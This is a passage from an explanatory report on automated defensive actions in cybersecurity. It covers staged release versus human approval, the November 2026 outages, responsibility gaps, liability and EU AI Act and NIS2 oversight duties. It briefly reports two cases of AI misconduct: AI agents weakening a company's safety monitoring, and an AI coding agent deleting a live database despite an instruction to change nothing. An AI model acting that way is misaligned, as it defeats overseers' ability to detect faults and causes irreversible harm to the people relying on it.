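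A person who had to approve each lockout would receive about five requests a second. They could not judge each request individually, but they might well see that the flood of requests was itself the attack, and refuse. Software can also limit the damage if it counts its own lockouts and stops after, say, 20 in ten minutes until someone reviews the case. But an intruder who really has stolen 200 passwords can then keep using most of them until that person responds.

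Remedies for accidental failures present a similar difficulty. After its outages, Cloudflare decided for each of its systems what should happen if a security check fails. Some now "fail open", meaning traffic continues without the check, and others "fail closed", meaning traffic stops. For bot detection, failing open is better than taking down a customer's site. But an attacker who can break a check that fails open can get past it, so the choice has to depend on what the check protects.

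### The outages of 12 to 17 November 2026

In mid-November 2026, so many well-known services failed within a few days that American politicians demanded explanations. Users filed 6.4 million reports of US outages with the monitoring site Downdetector in one week (Gioino, 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*). Officials and the affected companies found no evidence of the cyberattack that many people suspected. The idea soon spread that organisations had broken their own systems by rushing to install security fixes. AI tools had been finding flaws in common software at an unusual rate, and defenders were trying to fix them before attackers could use them.

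Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, reviewed the reports on nine of the outages and found explicit evidence of security patching in only one, at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. The table shows what the organisations or officials had said about each outage.

| Organisation | Date | Reported cause | Link to security patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12 November | Microsoft had brought new servers online | No hurried patch reported |
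| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | A new router overloaded the network | None |
| Workday | 13 November | A disaster-recovery site wrote to live databases | None |
| Anthropic | 13 November | Not published | Unknown |
| United Airlines | 16 November | Unspecified technical fault | Unknown |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Bug in software on its own hardware | A senator's office says so |
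| NSA | 17 November | Systems did not restart properly after a fix | Reported by officials |
| Apple | 17 November | An internal update | Unknown |
| Marriott | 17 November | Not published | Unknown |

The NSA's trouble came from fixes to PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. According to Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, the agency had itself told organisations in October to fix serious flaws in PHP immediately or take their systems offline, and attackers were using the flaws within days. When the NSA patched its own machines, some did "not come back up", said Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The classified network that staff use to communicate was disrupted for three days, according to Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*.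 Managers staggered working hours to avoid overloading it with simultaneous logins.

EconoTimes' *Clayton Says U.S. Outages Show No Signs of a Coordinated Cyberattack* (2026) notes that the agency's own statement mentioned scheduled maintenance but did not name PHP. However, CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several sources who gave the same explanation as Clayton, so that explanation seems reliable. If the work was scheduled, somebody had presumably approved it, and may have known that a restart could fail but decided that leaving the flaw open was worse.

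The evidence about the banks is weaker. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said faulty patches had contributed to the bank outages as well as the NSA's. JPMorgan publicly mentioned only a software bug. Both could be true, since a patch can introduce a bug or expose an old one, but the link is unproven without an account from the bank.

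The failure that disrupted the most travel occurred during a hardware upgrade rather than a patch, as a contractor replaced the FAA's old copper wires with fibre-optic lines. A new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, flooded the network with 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. AP's *FAA temporarily stops router installations connected to air travel stoppage* (2026) reports that radio and radar signals became intermittent at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights. The FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours as a precaution. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights between that Friday and Sunday, according to The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026). Four days after the stoppage, the FAA had not yet determined the root cause, and the router's manufacturer said its devices were working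 properly.

A different kind of precaution caused problems at Workday, which runs payroll and staff records for other companies. Services at its disaster-recovery site, meant to take over if the main site fails, unexpectedly wrote to the live databases and left the data inconsistent. Microsoft's outage lasted almost 24 hours. Goldstein lists "a months-old fix" among the causes of the week's failures, apparently referring to Microsoft's. Even if that fix was related to security, one that old hardly fits the theory of hurried patching.

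The popular explanation is well supported for one of the nine outages and may also explain a second. Downdetector's head of research told Gioino that the cluster was partly coincidence and that outages were declining overall. Companies are still under real pressure to patch. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in its products that month, and Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in fixing flaws that an AI model had found.

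### Approval compared with staged release

Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". That describes any approver at CrowdStrike or Cloudflare fairly well. Goldstein, a former Pentagon official who once ran Chicago's IT, still wants a person to sign off on whatever goes into live use, but says that person must understand the system. Both views suggest that approval is only as useful as the approver's knowledge of what the change will affect, and in these incidents often no one in the organisation had that knowledge.

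Staged release needs less foresight. The organisation sends a change to a small share of its machines, watches measures such as crashes and error rates, and then continues or reverses the change. Cloudflare already did this for new software before its outages. Each team defined success and failure in advance, the first stage covered only the company's own employees, and the system automatically reversed a failing release. Cloudflare did not stage configuration changes because they had to be fast, and CrowdStrike did not stage detection content for the same reason. Both companies have since extended staged release to these changes.

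Releasing an update in stages can limit damage more than requiring a person to approve it. As a rough calculation, suppose a faulty update would crash all 8 million machines that receive it. If the first stage covers 1% of them and the release stops there, 80,000 machines crash. Without stages, an approver who misses the fault lets all 8 million crash. To keep the average damage as low as the staged release does, the approver would have to catch 99 of every 100 such faults, including ones like CrowdStrike's that got past every test.

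The calculation favours staging because it assumes that the fault shows up at once on every machine, which many faults do not. If a fault crashes a proportion q of machines, the probability that a trial on n machines shows at least one crash is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For a fault that affects one machine in 10,000, a trial on 1,000 machines has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. A trial can also miss faults that take time to appear. The FAA's contractor installed its routers site by site, and the FAA says that one installed in Texas three weeks before the stoppage also malfunctioned. Installing them this way offered little protection because the country's control centres all shared a network, so one bad router could disrupt most of them.

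Before Cloudflare's November outage, engineers introduced the database permissions gradually, but the file that the database produced still went to every machine every few minutes. The company's new release system therefore also covers data files and individual settings, so that a change's output spreads in stages too. Cloudflare said in May 2026 that this work would have avoided both outages. That claim deserves some caution because the company is assessing its own repairs, but it is plausible, since both faults caused obvious errors within minutes on the machines they reached.

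Staged release also depends on monitoring that still works when something goes wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. If the software that makes a change can also alter the monitoring that would reveal a fault, finding no faults in the first stage is only weak evidence that the change is safe.

The main objection to staging is that it takes time. Goldstein writes that he used to let patches "bake in", waiting until other organisations had found out whether a fix broke anything, but that defenders no longer have time for this. Cliff Steinhauer of the non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff can't fully test every update because there are too many and attackers can exploit the known flaws in the meantime. Steinhauer compares the resulting outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is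 disruptive but better than a collapse.

This is a strong argument against waiting for weeks but not against waiting for half an hour. A trial of a few minutes would have exposed the CrowdStrike fault, and Cloudflare concluded after its outages that near-instant deployment to the whole network is "rarely necessary". Human approval also takes time, and a short trial will often produce more information in that time than a reviewer reading a description of the change. Where both are possible, the reviewer can look at the trial results before the change is deployed more widely.

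Some protective actions can't be rolled out in stages. If an intruder is spreading through 50 machines, isolating one and watching for an hour gives the intruder another hour on the other 49. Staging works for updates, detection rules and settings, and for testing a new playbook before anyone relies on it, but it can't test the decision to isolate a particular server during an attack.

Testing a change on a small share of systems first is also of little use when there is only one system. A software company can release a new version to 1% of its customers, but a power station with one reactor doesn't have that option. It can test the fix on a copy of the equipment, if it has one that includes the relevant connections. At Hatch, a test copy of the office computer would have restarted without incident unless it was also connected to a copy of the control system. For equipment like this, approval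 by someone who knows the process can still catch what a test would miss. That would have meant asking a technician at Hatch who knew that the two networks exchanged data.

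## Who answers when an automated action goes wrong

A technician at Hatch might have caught the mistake, which is one reason to consult a person before acting. Accountability, the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain a decision and bear its consequences, is a separate reason. It would apply even if people caught no more mistakes than software does, because someone still has to answer for the mistakes that nobody catches. The argument runs as follows:

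1. When a protective action harms people, someone should explain it to them, face a sanction if they were at fault, and make amends.
2. Software can do none of these things.
3. So a person or an organisation must hold the decision, meaning that they have the authority to make it and will answer for it.

The second premise needs care now that security products can write fluent accounts of their own actions. A language model can generate an explanation of why it isolated a server, but it loses nothing if the explanation is false. It has no money to compensate a customer, and switching it off may protect future customers but doesn't help the one already harmed. An organisation can pay compensation, but it may still be hard to blame, since companies and bureaucracies have "no soul to blame and no body to kick", a phrase that *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de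 Sio and Mecacci, 2021) takes from an earlier writer.

The conclusion doesn't require anyone to approve each action. An analyst who approves every laptop isolation would satisfy it, but so might a manager who decided six months earlier to let the software isolate laptops by itself.

### Accountability before and after the event

Accountability can give the victims of an incident an explanation and perhaps compensation, and the prospect of having to answer for one may make people more careful beforehand. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a proposal for dividing security work between people and AI, emphasizes this preventive effect. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly argue that designers and operators have less reason to invest in safety, attention and skill if they can regularly escape blame.

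Research on pilots only partly supports this idea. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes two flight-simulation studies, one with students and one with commercial pilots. Participants who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. But in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots in an experiment and found no significant difference in their performance. Only the pilots who reported an internal sense of accountability checked more.

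Conscientiousness may lead pilots both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, so the feeling may not cause the checking. Airline pilots also already carry formal responsibility for the aircraft, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. Still, the result gives SOCs reason to doubt that analysts will look harder because their names appear on an approval form.

### The responsibility gap

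It is unfair to blame someone for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that when learning machines cause harm, there will often be nobody who could have foreseen or prevented it.

Responsibility for an ordinary machine depends on its operating manual, which describes what the machine does in normal use. An operator who has the manual can predict the machine's behaviour and is responsible for the results. If the machine does something the manual doesn't describe, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the candle's maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

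Matthias describes a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses an important meeting. The operator gave no command that caused the delay, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what the system would learn in that building. The delay was not necessarily a defect either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. A responsibility gap exists if nobody had enough control to be fairly blamed.

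When a detector learns what is normal on each customer's network, the vendor doesn't know in advance what it will learn at a particular water company, and the company may be unable to inspect what it has learned. But both can know roughly how often it is wrong. A manager who lets software isolate servers on weak evidence can predict that it will isolate some wrongly, even without knowing which ones.

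Matthias considers this reply in a footnote and rejects it because a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error. That is true, but the manager accepted a certain rate of errors on a certain class of server, rather than any particular error, and had enough knowledge and control to answer for that choice.

Other philosophers have challenged the argument too. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. Matthias himself gives an example of a harmless gap. If a remotely controlled Mars vehicle with a 20-minute radio delay falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody blames the technician and society absorbs the loss.

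Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the problem is wider than Matthias does. In their view, he describes only a gap in culpability, where nobody deserves blame. They add that people may be unable to explain their AI-assisted decisions to one another, public bodies may be unable to explain theirs to citizens, and engineers may not regard preventing harm as their job. These gaps don't depend on machines that learn. Large organisations have long produced them by spreading a decision over so many people that no one person is clearly at fault, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The outages at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare fit this view, since they came from a miscounted field, a database query and an old bug rather than anything a machine had learned.

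### Meaningful human control

One response is to design systems that prevent the gap. In the debate over autonomous weapons, campaigners and governments demanded "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines it by two conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the facts and moral reasons that matter to the people behind it, and would behave differently if those changed. An image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies failed to do this. It had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. The software in Kang and colleagues' migration scenario failed in a similar way, because it responded to the renaming of files and not to whether anyone was attacking.

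Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where a driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink. By the same reasoning, a security manager who is asleep when software isolates a server can still be responsible if they turned the function on knowing that it had no access to the change calendar.

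The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could easily happen in a SOC. The vendor's engineers might know that the detector handles bulk migrations badly but consider that the customer's concern, while the SOC supervisor accepts responsibility but wrongly believes the tool checks for planned work. They would all be acting in good faith, but none of them would have both kinds of understanding.

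Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person in the loop is not enough for control, since that person may only be pressing a button when a light comes on. They also think it is not always necessary, because people can exercise control from further away in time and space. Some critics of autonomous weapons disagree and insist that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still set a high standard for control, and they doubt that military commanders currently meet it. Users should check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers should make that check possible. A SOC could start by asking the vendor what the tool does during a migration.

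### One wrongly isolated server

In the migration scenario, software isolates a server during approved work, and it can be hard to find the person responsible. Suppose the company hires a managed service provider to watch its network at night, buys the detection software from an AI vendor and rents the server from a cloud provider. The table adapts the duties and records that Kang and colleagues assign to such parties, and adds an excuse each might offer.

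| Party | What it controlled | Possible excuse | Record that would test the excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator on shift | Releasing the server after the isolation | The software acted before anyone could look | Times of the alert, the action and the operator's response |
| SOC supervisor | Which actions the software could take alone, and what it knew about planned work | Nobody told the SOC about the migration | Past versions of the rules, and records of override and rollback drills |
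| AI vendor | The detector, its updates and its stated limits | The customer allowed isolation on an important server | Model and policy versions, test reports |
| Managed service provider | Overnight monitoring and escalation | The contract covered alerts, not the customer's projects | Escalation log and service agreement |
| Cloud provider | The platform that carried out the command, and its logs | The command came from an authorised account | Log of commands and the accounts that sent them |

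Each excuse could be true. Kang and colleagues place most of the responsibility on the company that deployed the software, because it did not pass on the information about the migration. They assign some to the supplier, because its detector made errors too easily when its input changed, and some to the infrastructure provider, for how it delivered the logs. Including the infrastructure provider is odd, since the logs in their scenario pass the test for completeness.

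Blame can be hard to assign here for several reasons. The people who planned the migration knew the decisive fact, but they belong to none of the five parties in the table, and perhaps nobody had made them responsible for telling the SOC. The vendor and the customer can each blame a choice the other made. If the cloud provider's log shows only that the vendor's software sent the command, investigators can't tell from it whether a model, a playbook or a member of staff chose the action. Kang and colleagues therefore want every command tied to the exact versions of the model, policy and playbook behind it.

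Delay also makes it harder to establish who is responsible. The supervisor may have written the isolation rule in March, before anyone had planned the October migration. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with autonomous cyber weapons, where a delay between authorisation and attack lets a commander deny knowing what the weapon would do. Under international law, the acts of a military cyber command count as acts of the state, whoever or whatever carried them out. Convicting the commander is harder, and one international tribunal held that knowing of some risk, however low, was not enough.

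A company could similarly accept at once that the isolation was its own act and compensate its customers, and work out later whether any employee or supplier was at fault.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Blame that belongs to many people can also fall on one of them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, as the person nearest the accident, takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

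One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident worse. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full while the core lost water. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident.

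Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. American aviation rules treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under those rules, if the handover causes an accident, only the pilot can have failed. A security product that gives an analyst 60 seconds to veto an isolation would divide responsibility in much the same way, because it would meet its specification even if the analyst didn't work out the problem in time.

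In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's original automatic braking. The local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, but that charges against the safety driver were possible.

Elish writes about press coverage and public perception, not legal liability, and the few accidents she selected can't show how common crumple zones are. She gives the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, as a counterexample. It gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and by the time the story became public, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects crumple zones to form mostly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident.

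Recent software failures have not always followed her pattern. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare published detailed accounts attributing their failures to faults in their own code and procedures. Ghanem describes a 2025 trial in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database despite an instruction to change nothing. The vendor's chief executive answered for it in public, and the company separated test data from live data and improved its rollback. There was no obvious junior employee to blame in those cases, but there would be one when software isolates a single server at one company and the log shows that an analyst approved it.

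### What security staff report

In May 2026, ISC2, a membership and certification body for security professionals, surveyed 856 professionals who use AI in their work (*Rethinking AI Impact on Cybersecurity Roles*, 2026). Half said their organisation ultimately holds human decision-makers accountable when an action recommended by AI leads to an incorrect outcome. Another 21% said accountability depends on how serious the problem is, 10% described it as ambiguous and 8% said nobody clearly owns the outcome.

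The remaining 11% or so of respondents had not yet seen such a mistake. Excluding them, the share that holds human decision-makers accountable rises to about 56%, and about one in five respondents reports ambiguity or no clear owner. The ISC2 (2026) press release introduces these figures with "Accountability remains human-led", which is a generous reading of them.

The answer "human decision-makers" could mean the analyst who followed the recommendation, the manager who set the rules or the executive who bought the product. It could therefore describe either sound accountability or a moral crumple zone. The question covers only actions that AI recommended, so the answers may not apply to software that acts alone.

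More worryingly, 24% of respondents said their employer often or very often expects them to act on AI security outputs without fully understanding how the AI produced them, and another 40% said this happens sometimes. If those people also take the blame for mistakes, their position resembles that of Elish's operators, but ISC2 doesn't report how many do. Among respondents whose stress had risen because of AI, 59% were highly concerned about unclear accountability, compared with 43% of those whose stress had fallen.

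### From answering to approving

The argument that someone must approve each automated action because someone must answer for it depends on the premise that people can answer only for actions they individually approved. Few people accept this premise in other settings. Most would hold a manufacturer responsible for a candle that explodes and a drunk driver responsible for a crash, even though neither approved what happened.

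Ghanem reaches the same conclusion by asking what people must still do once machines can check other machines. People must still decide what the system is supposed to achieve, answer for what it does, and be able to stop it, none of which requires them to approve individual actions.

Matthias adds a practical objection, using the example of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to confirm each diagnosis would defeat the machine's purpose. The same applies to a company that bought automatic isolation because nobody is on duty at night, though the objection is weaker if an analyst is on call and can answer within minutes.

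Approval can still be worth having for reasons other than accountability. One is context, since an approver who had attended the migration meeting would have known a fact that nobody could have written into the rules months before. Another is that the action may not be reversible. Ghanem would require approval before software isolates a production server unless automatic restoration exists and has passed a test.

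Requiring an analyst to approve each action makes it easier to identify who is responsible when one goes wrong. A manager who authorised a general rule can say that they never imagined this case, but an analyst who approved the isolation of this particular server can't. Whether it is fair to blame the analyst depends on what they could see and how long they had to decide. If they had only a score and a button, they can be named as the approver even though they had no real control over the decision.

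Ghanem proposes separating three human roles that discussions of oversight often merge:

- The **operator** performs or approves individual actions, and needs the skill, information and time to judge them. Someone without these should not count as oversight at all.
- The **supervisor** sets the detailed limits within which software acts alone, watches it work, can stop it, and checks a sample of its actions afterwards.
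- The **accountable owner** decides which kinds of action software may take alone, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the outcome, even when no person took part in the action.

In the migration scenario, dividing responsibility among the operator, the supervisor and the owner is fairer than blaming whoever was on shift. The operator approved nothing and would answer only for being slow to release the server. The supervisor would have to explain why the software had no information about planned work, and the owner would have to explain why the software could isolate a customer-facing server without that information.

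Ghanem insists that the owner have real authority, because an owner without the budget or power to change the system would just be a more senior person taking the blame for failures they could not prevent. He also wants the owner to be independent of the team that builds or runs the models. This guards against conflicts of interest, but an outsider may understand the system less well, and understanding is one of the two things the tracing condition requires. The proposal is conceptual and has not been tested in a working SOC.

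### Liability without approval

An organisation can also be held responsible for its software without proof that any individual was at fault. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes even if it was not careless. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal link, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and the opportunity to act otherwise. The customer whose service went down could claim against the company that deployed the software, which could then try to recover the money from its vendor or service provider. Insurance could spread the cost further.

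Liability also influences decisions in advance by changing a company's financial incentives. In the earlier calculation, wrongly isolating the server cost £50,000 and a real attack cost £100,000, so isolation was worthwhile once the probability of an attack exceeded about 33%. If customers bear £45,000 of the cost of a wrongful isolation, a company that counts only its own £5,000 will isolate the server at a probability of about 5%. Making the company pay the customers' share raises the threshold back to about 33%.

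But liability for wrongful isolations alone can push the threshold too high. Suppose customers would also bear £80,000 of the damage from an attack and couldn't claim it back. The company then weighs the full £50,000 cost of a wrongful isolation against only £20,000 of its own losses, and waits until an attack is 71% likely. An analyst faces the same imbalance if managers punish wrongful isolations but rarely trace missed intrusions to anyone. To avoid rewarding inaction, the rules also have to cover harm from failing to act.

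Recovering money from a supplier depends on evidence. Kang and colleagues propose recording the alert, the software's confidence, the versions of its model and policy, its commands and any human override, all in a log that the software can't rewrite. After an incident, the deploying company would be responsible for failures in its limits, logging or updates, the vendor for unsafe updates, and the infrastructure provider for failing to deliver evidence. They also offer a formula for weighing some of these failures. A company that meets their seven conditions, which include tested overrides and independent evaluation, could show that it took due care, but it wouldn't automatically gain legal immunity.

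Logs have limits as evidence. Kang and colleagues' default test passes a log if at least 95% of the required records are available, but the missing 5% might include the one that shows what information the software had about the migration. Even a complete log records only what happened. Unless somebody had assigned the duty beforehand, the log can't settle whether the supervisor should have asked about planned work or the migration team should have reported it unprompted.

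Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that new liability rules can close every responsibility gap. Compensating the customer doesn't explain the failure or make an engineer feel responsible for preventing the next one. A company that treats claims as a routine expense could pay promptly after every outage and leave the isolation rule unchanged. Strict liability therefore works better alongside an accountable owner who must explain the failure and has the power to change the rule.

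## What laws and official guidance require

Some rules govern how people must oversee security software or who must approve its use before anything goes wrong, unlike liability rules, which settle who pays after the software makes a mistake such as wrongly isolating a server. The most explicit oversight rule is in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, but it doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest and may never cover most security tools. The binding rules already in force in the EU and the United States mostly concern managers' duties and changes to equipment. Security agencies have published the most detailed guidance on when a person should approve an automated action, but it isn't binding.

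### The oversight duty in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category defined mainly by a system's purpose. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Article 14 covers human oversight. Under the current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

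- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it has done
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar

If this duty covered the software that isolated the water company's pump workstation, the operator would need a way to release the workstation and to stop the software from isolating anything else. Nobody would have to approve the isolation beforehand. Article 14 requires prior approval in only one case, the remote identification of people by their faces or other physical traits, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Lawmakers wrote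 no similar rule for infrastructure, so a person on the loop can satisfy Article 14 if the supervision is effective.

The requirement to halt in a safe state is hard to apply to a defensive tool. Stopping the tool during an attack leaves the network undefended, and the machines it has already isolated stay cut off until somebody releases them. The provider has to decide which state counts as safe, much as Cloudflare had to decide which of its checks should fail open.

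The clause on automation bias requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias, but a person can know about it and still accept a wrong verdict. One expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warned that too many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once a human is watching it.

Deployers have a matching duty under Article 26(2) to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* points out. The guide treats a stop button as the minimum.

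### Which infrastructure systems count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* summarises the infrastructure entry as covering AI systems used as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The entry does not include hospitals or railways, although product-safety laws bring some of their equipment under the Act.

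The classification then depends on what counts as a "safety component". Recital 55, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect its physical integrity, or people's health and safety and property, but that the infrastructure can function without (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). A water pressure monitor is a typical example.

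In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines with more examples. The table is based on the Commission's page and on *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Predicting network load, managing trouble tickets |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in grid data to monitor stability, load or shutdown procedures | – |
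| Gas | – | Predicting pipeline maintenance while separate safety systems keep working |
| Road traffic | – | Suggesting better traffic flow without directly changing traffic management |

The European Commission issued its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) for feedback, so the final examples may differ. In the gas and traffic examples, an independent safety system or a person stands between the AI and any physical effect, which seems to keep the AI out of the high-risk class. But the grid monitor is high-risk even though it may do no more than raise an alert.

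### The exclusion for cybersecurity

An intrusion detector at the same electricity company might examine the same data with the same method as the grid monitor, but it would probably not be high-risk. Under Recital 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. Software that isolates machines, revokes credentials or blocks traffic would then fall outside the infrastructure entry, and Article 14 wouldn't apply to it.

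The exclusion is based on a tool's purpose, but a defensive action can do physical harm whatever its purpose. Isolating the pump workstation to stop an intruder stops the operators from monitoring the pumps, just as an equipment fault would. Still, there is a case for the exclusion, because most security tools can't injure anybody and a heavy compliance process could delay improvements that defenders need.

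The scope of the exclusion is uncertain. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't override an article. The word "solely" may also rule out a product that monitors for both intruders and failing pumps, because it has a second purpose.

The 2026 amendments to the Act made the question harder. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed one route into the class. A component now performs a "safety function" only if its intended purpose, which the provider determines, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things like automation, convenience or performance do not qualify. But the new Article 6(1b) adds any AI system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

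A vendor could argue that its isolation software exists for cybersecurity and that Article 6(1b) is only an exception to the preceding list of conveniences, since it begins by referring to that list. A regulator could reply that Article 6(1b) covers any dangerous malfunction, including wrongly isolating a pump workstation. Both readings are reasonable. The exclusion looks secure for tools on office networks but much less so for tools that can act on OT.

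The choice of argument also affects what a regulator can inspect. A provider that thinks its system is on the Annex III list but poses no significant risk must document that assessment, and authorities can ask to see it. A provider that relies on Recital 55 claims that its tool was never on the list, so this documentation duty wouldn't apply.

The Act's AI literacy duty already applies to security tools, whatever their risk class. From February 2025, it required providers and deployers to ensure that staff who operate their systems had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026, they need only take measures to support the development of that literacy, and they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

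### When the oversight duty begins

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including infrastructure. It postponed the date to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

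Industrial machinery, which matters for OT, is now handled separately. The Commission must add requirements to the EU's machinery regulation that reflect those in the AI Act, including those on oversight, and the requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the oversight duty covers a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The first unit sold determines the date for the whole model, so a vendor that lawfully sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include a city-run water company, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Security products frequently receive new detection rules and retrained models, and the regulation doesn't specify when such updates add up to a significant design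 change.

The delay gives standards bodies time to define effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes standards for testing compliance with Article 14 as still under development. The Commission must also write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. Until the standards and guidelines exist, a provider has little official basis for judging whether its override button meets Article 14's requirements.

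### Duties that already bind managers in Europe

NIS2 is the EU's main cybersecurity directive, so it has no exclusion for defensive tools. It mostly covers medium and large organisations in sectors including energy, transport, health, drinking water, wastewater and digital infrastructure. It also covers companies that provide managed security services, so an outsourced security operations centre (SOC) has its own duties. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and many were late.

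Under Article 20, an organisation's management body must approve its cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Members of that body must take training that enables them to identify risks and assess the organisation's security practices. National law must allow them to be held liable if the organisation breaks its security duties. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

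NIS2 does not require a person to approve automated actions, and its recitals encourage using AI to detect and prevent attacks. It comes close to requiring the kind of accountable owner Ghanem proposes. A board that considered the risks before approving automatic isolation would probably have met its duty, even if the software later isolated the wrong server.

A board is likely to approve a general containment policy, while a SOC supervisor decides that it covers the customer-facing server. The directive makes the board answerable for this arrangement but doesn't require it to have seen the supervisor's decision. However, security measures must include business continuity and incident handling, so a board that never asked how the company would cope if a server were wrongly isolated would find it hard to defend its oversight.

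### American rules about changing equipment

The main federal rules that affect automated action in American infrastructure predate AI agents. They apply sector by sector and regulate changes to equipment, whether a person or a machine makes the change.

Owners and operators of the high-voltage electricity grid must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes and a federal regulator approves. Each company must name a senior manager responsible for compliance. For its more important control systems, it must keep a record of the installed software, security fixes and open network ports, and authorise any change that departs from that record. Before making such a change, it must also identify which security controls could be affected.

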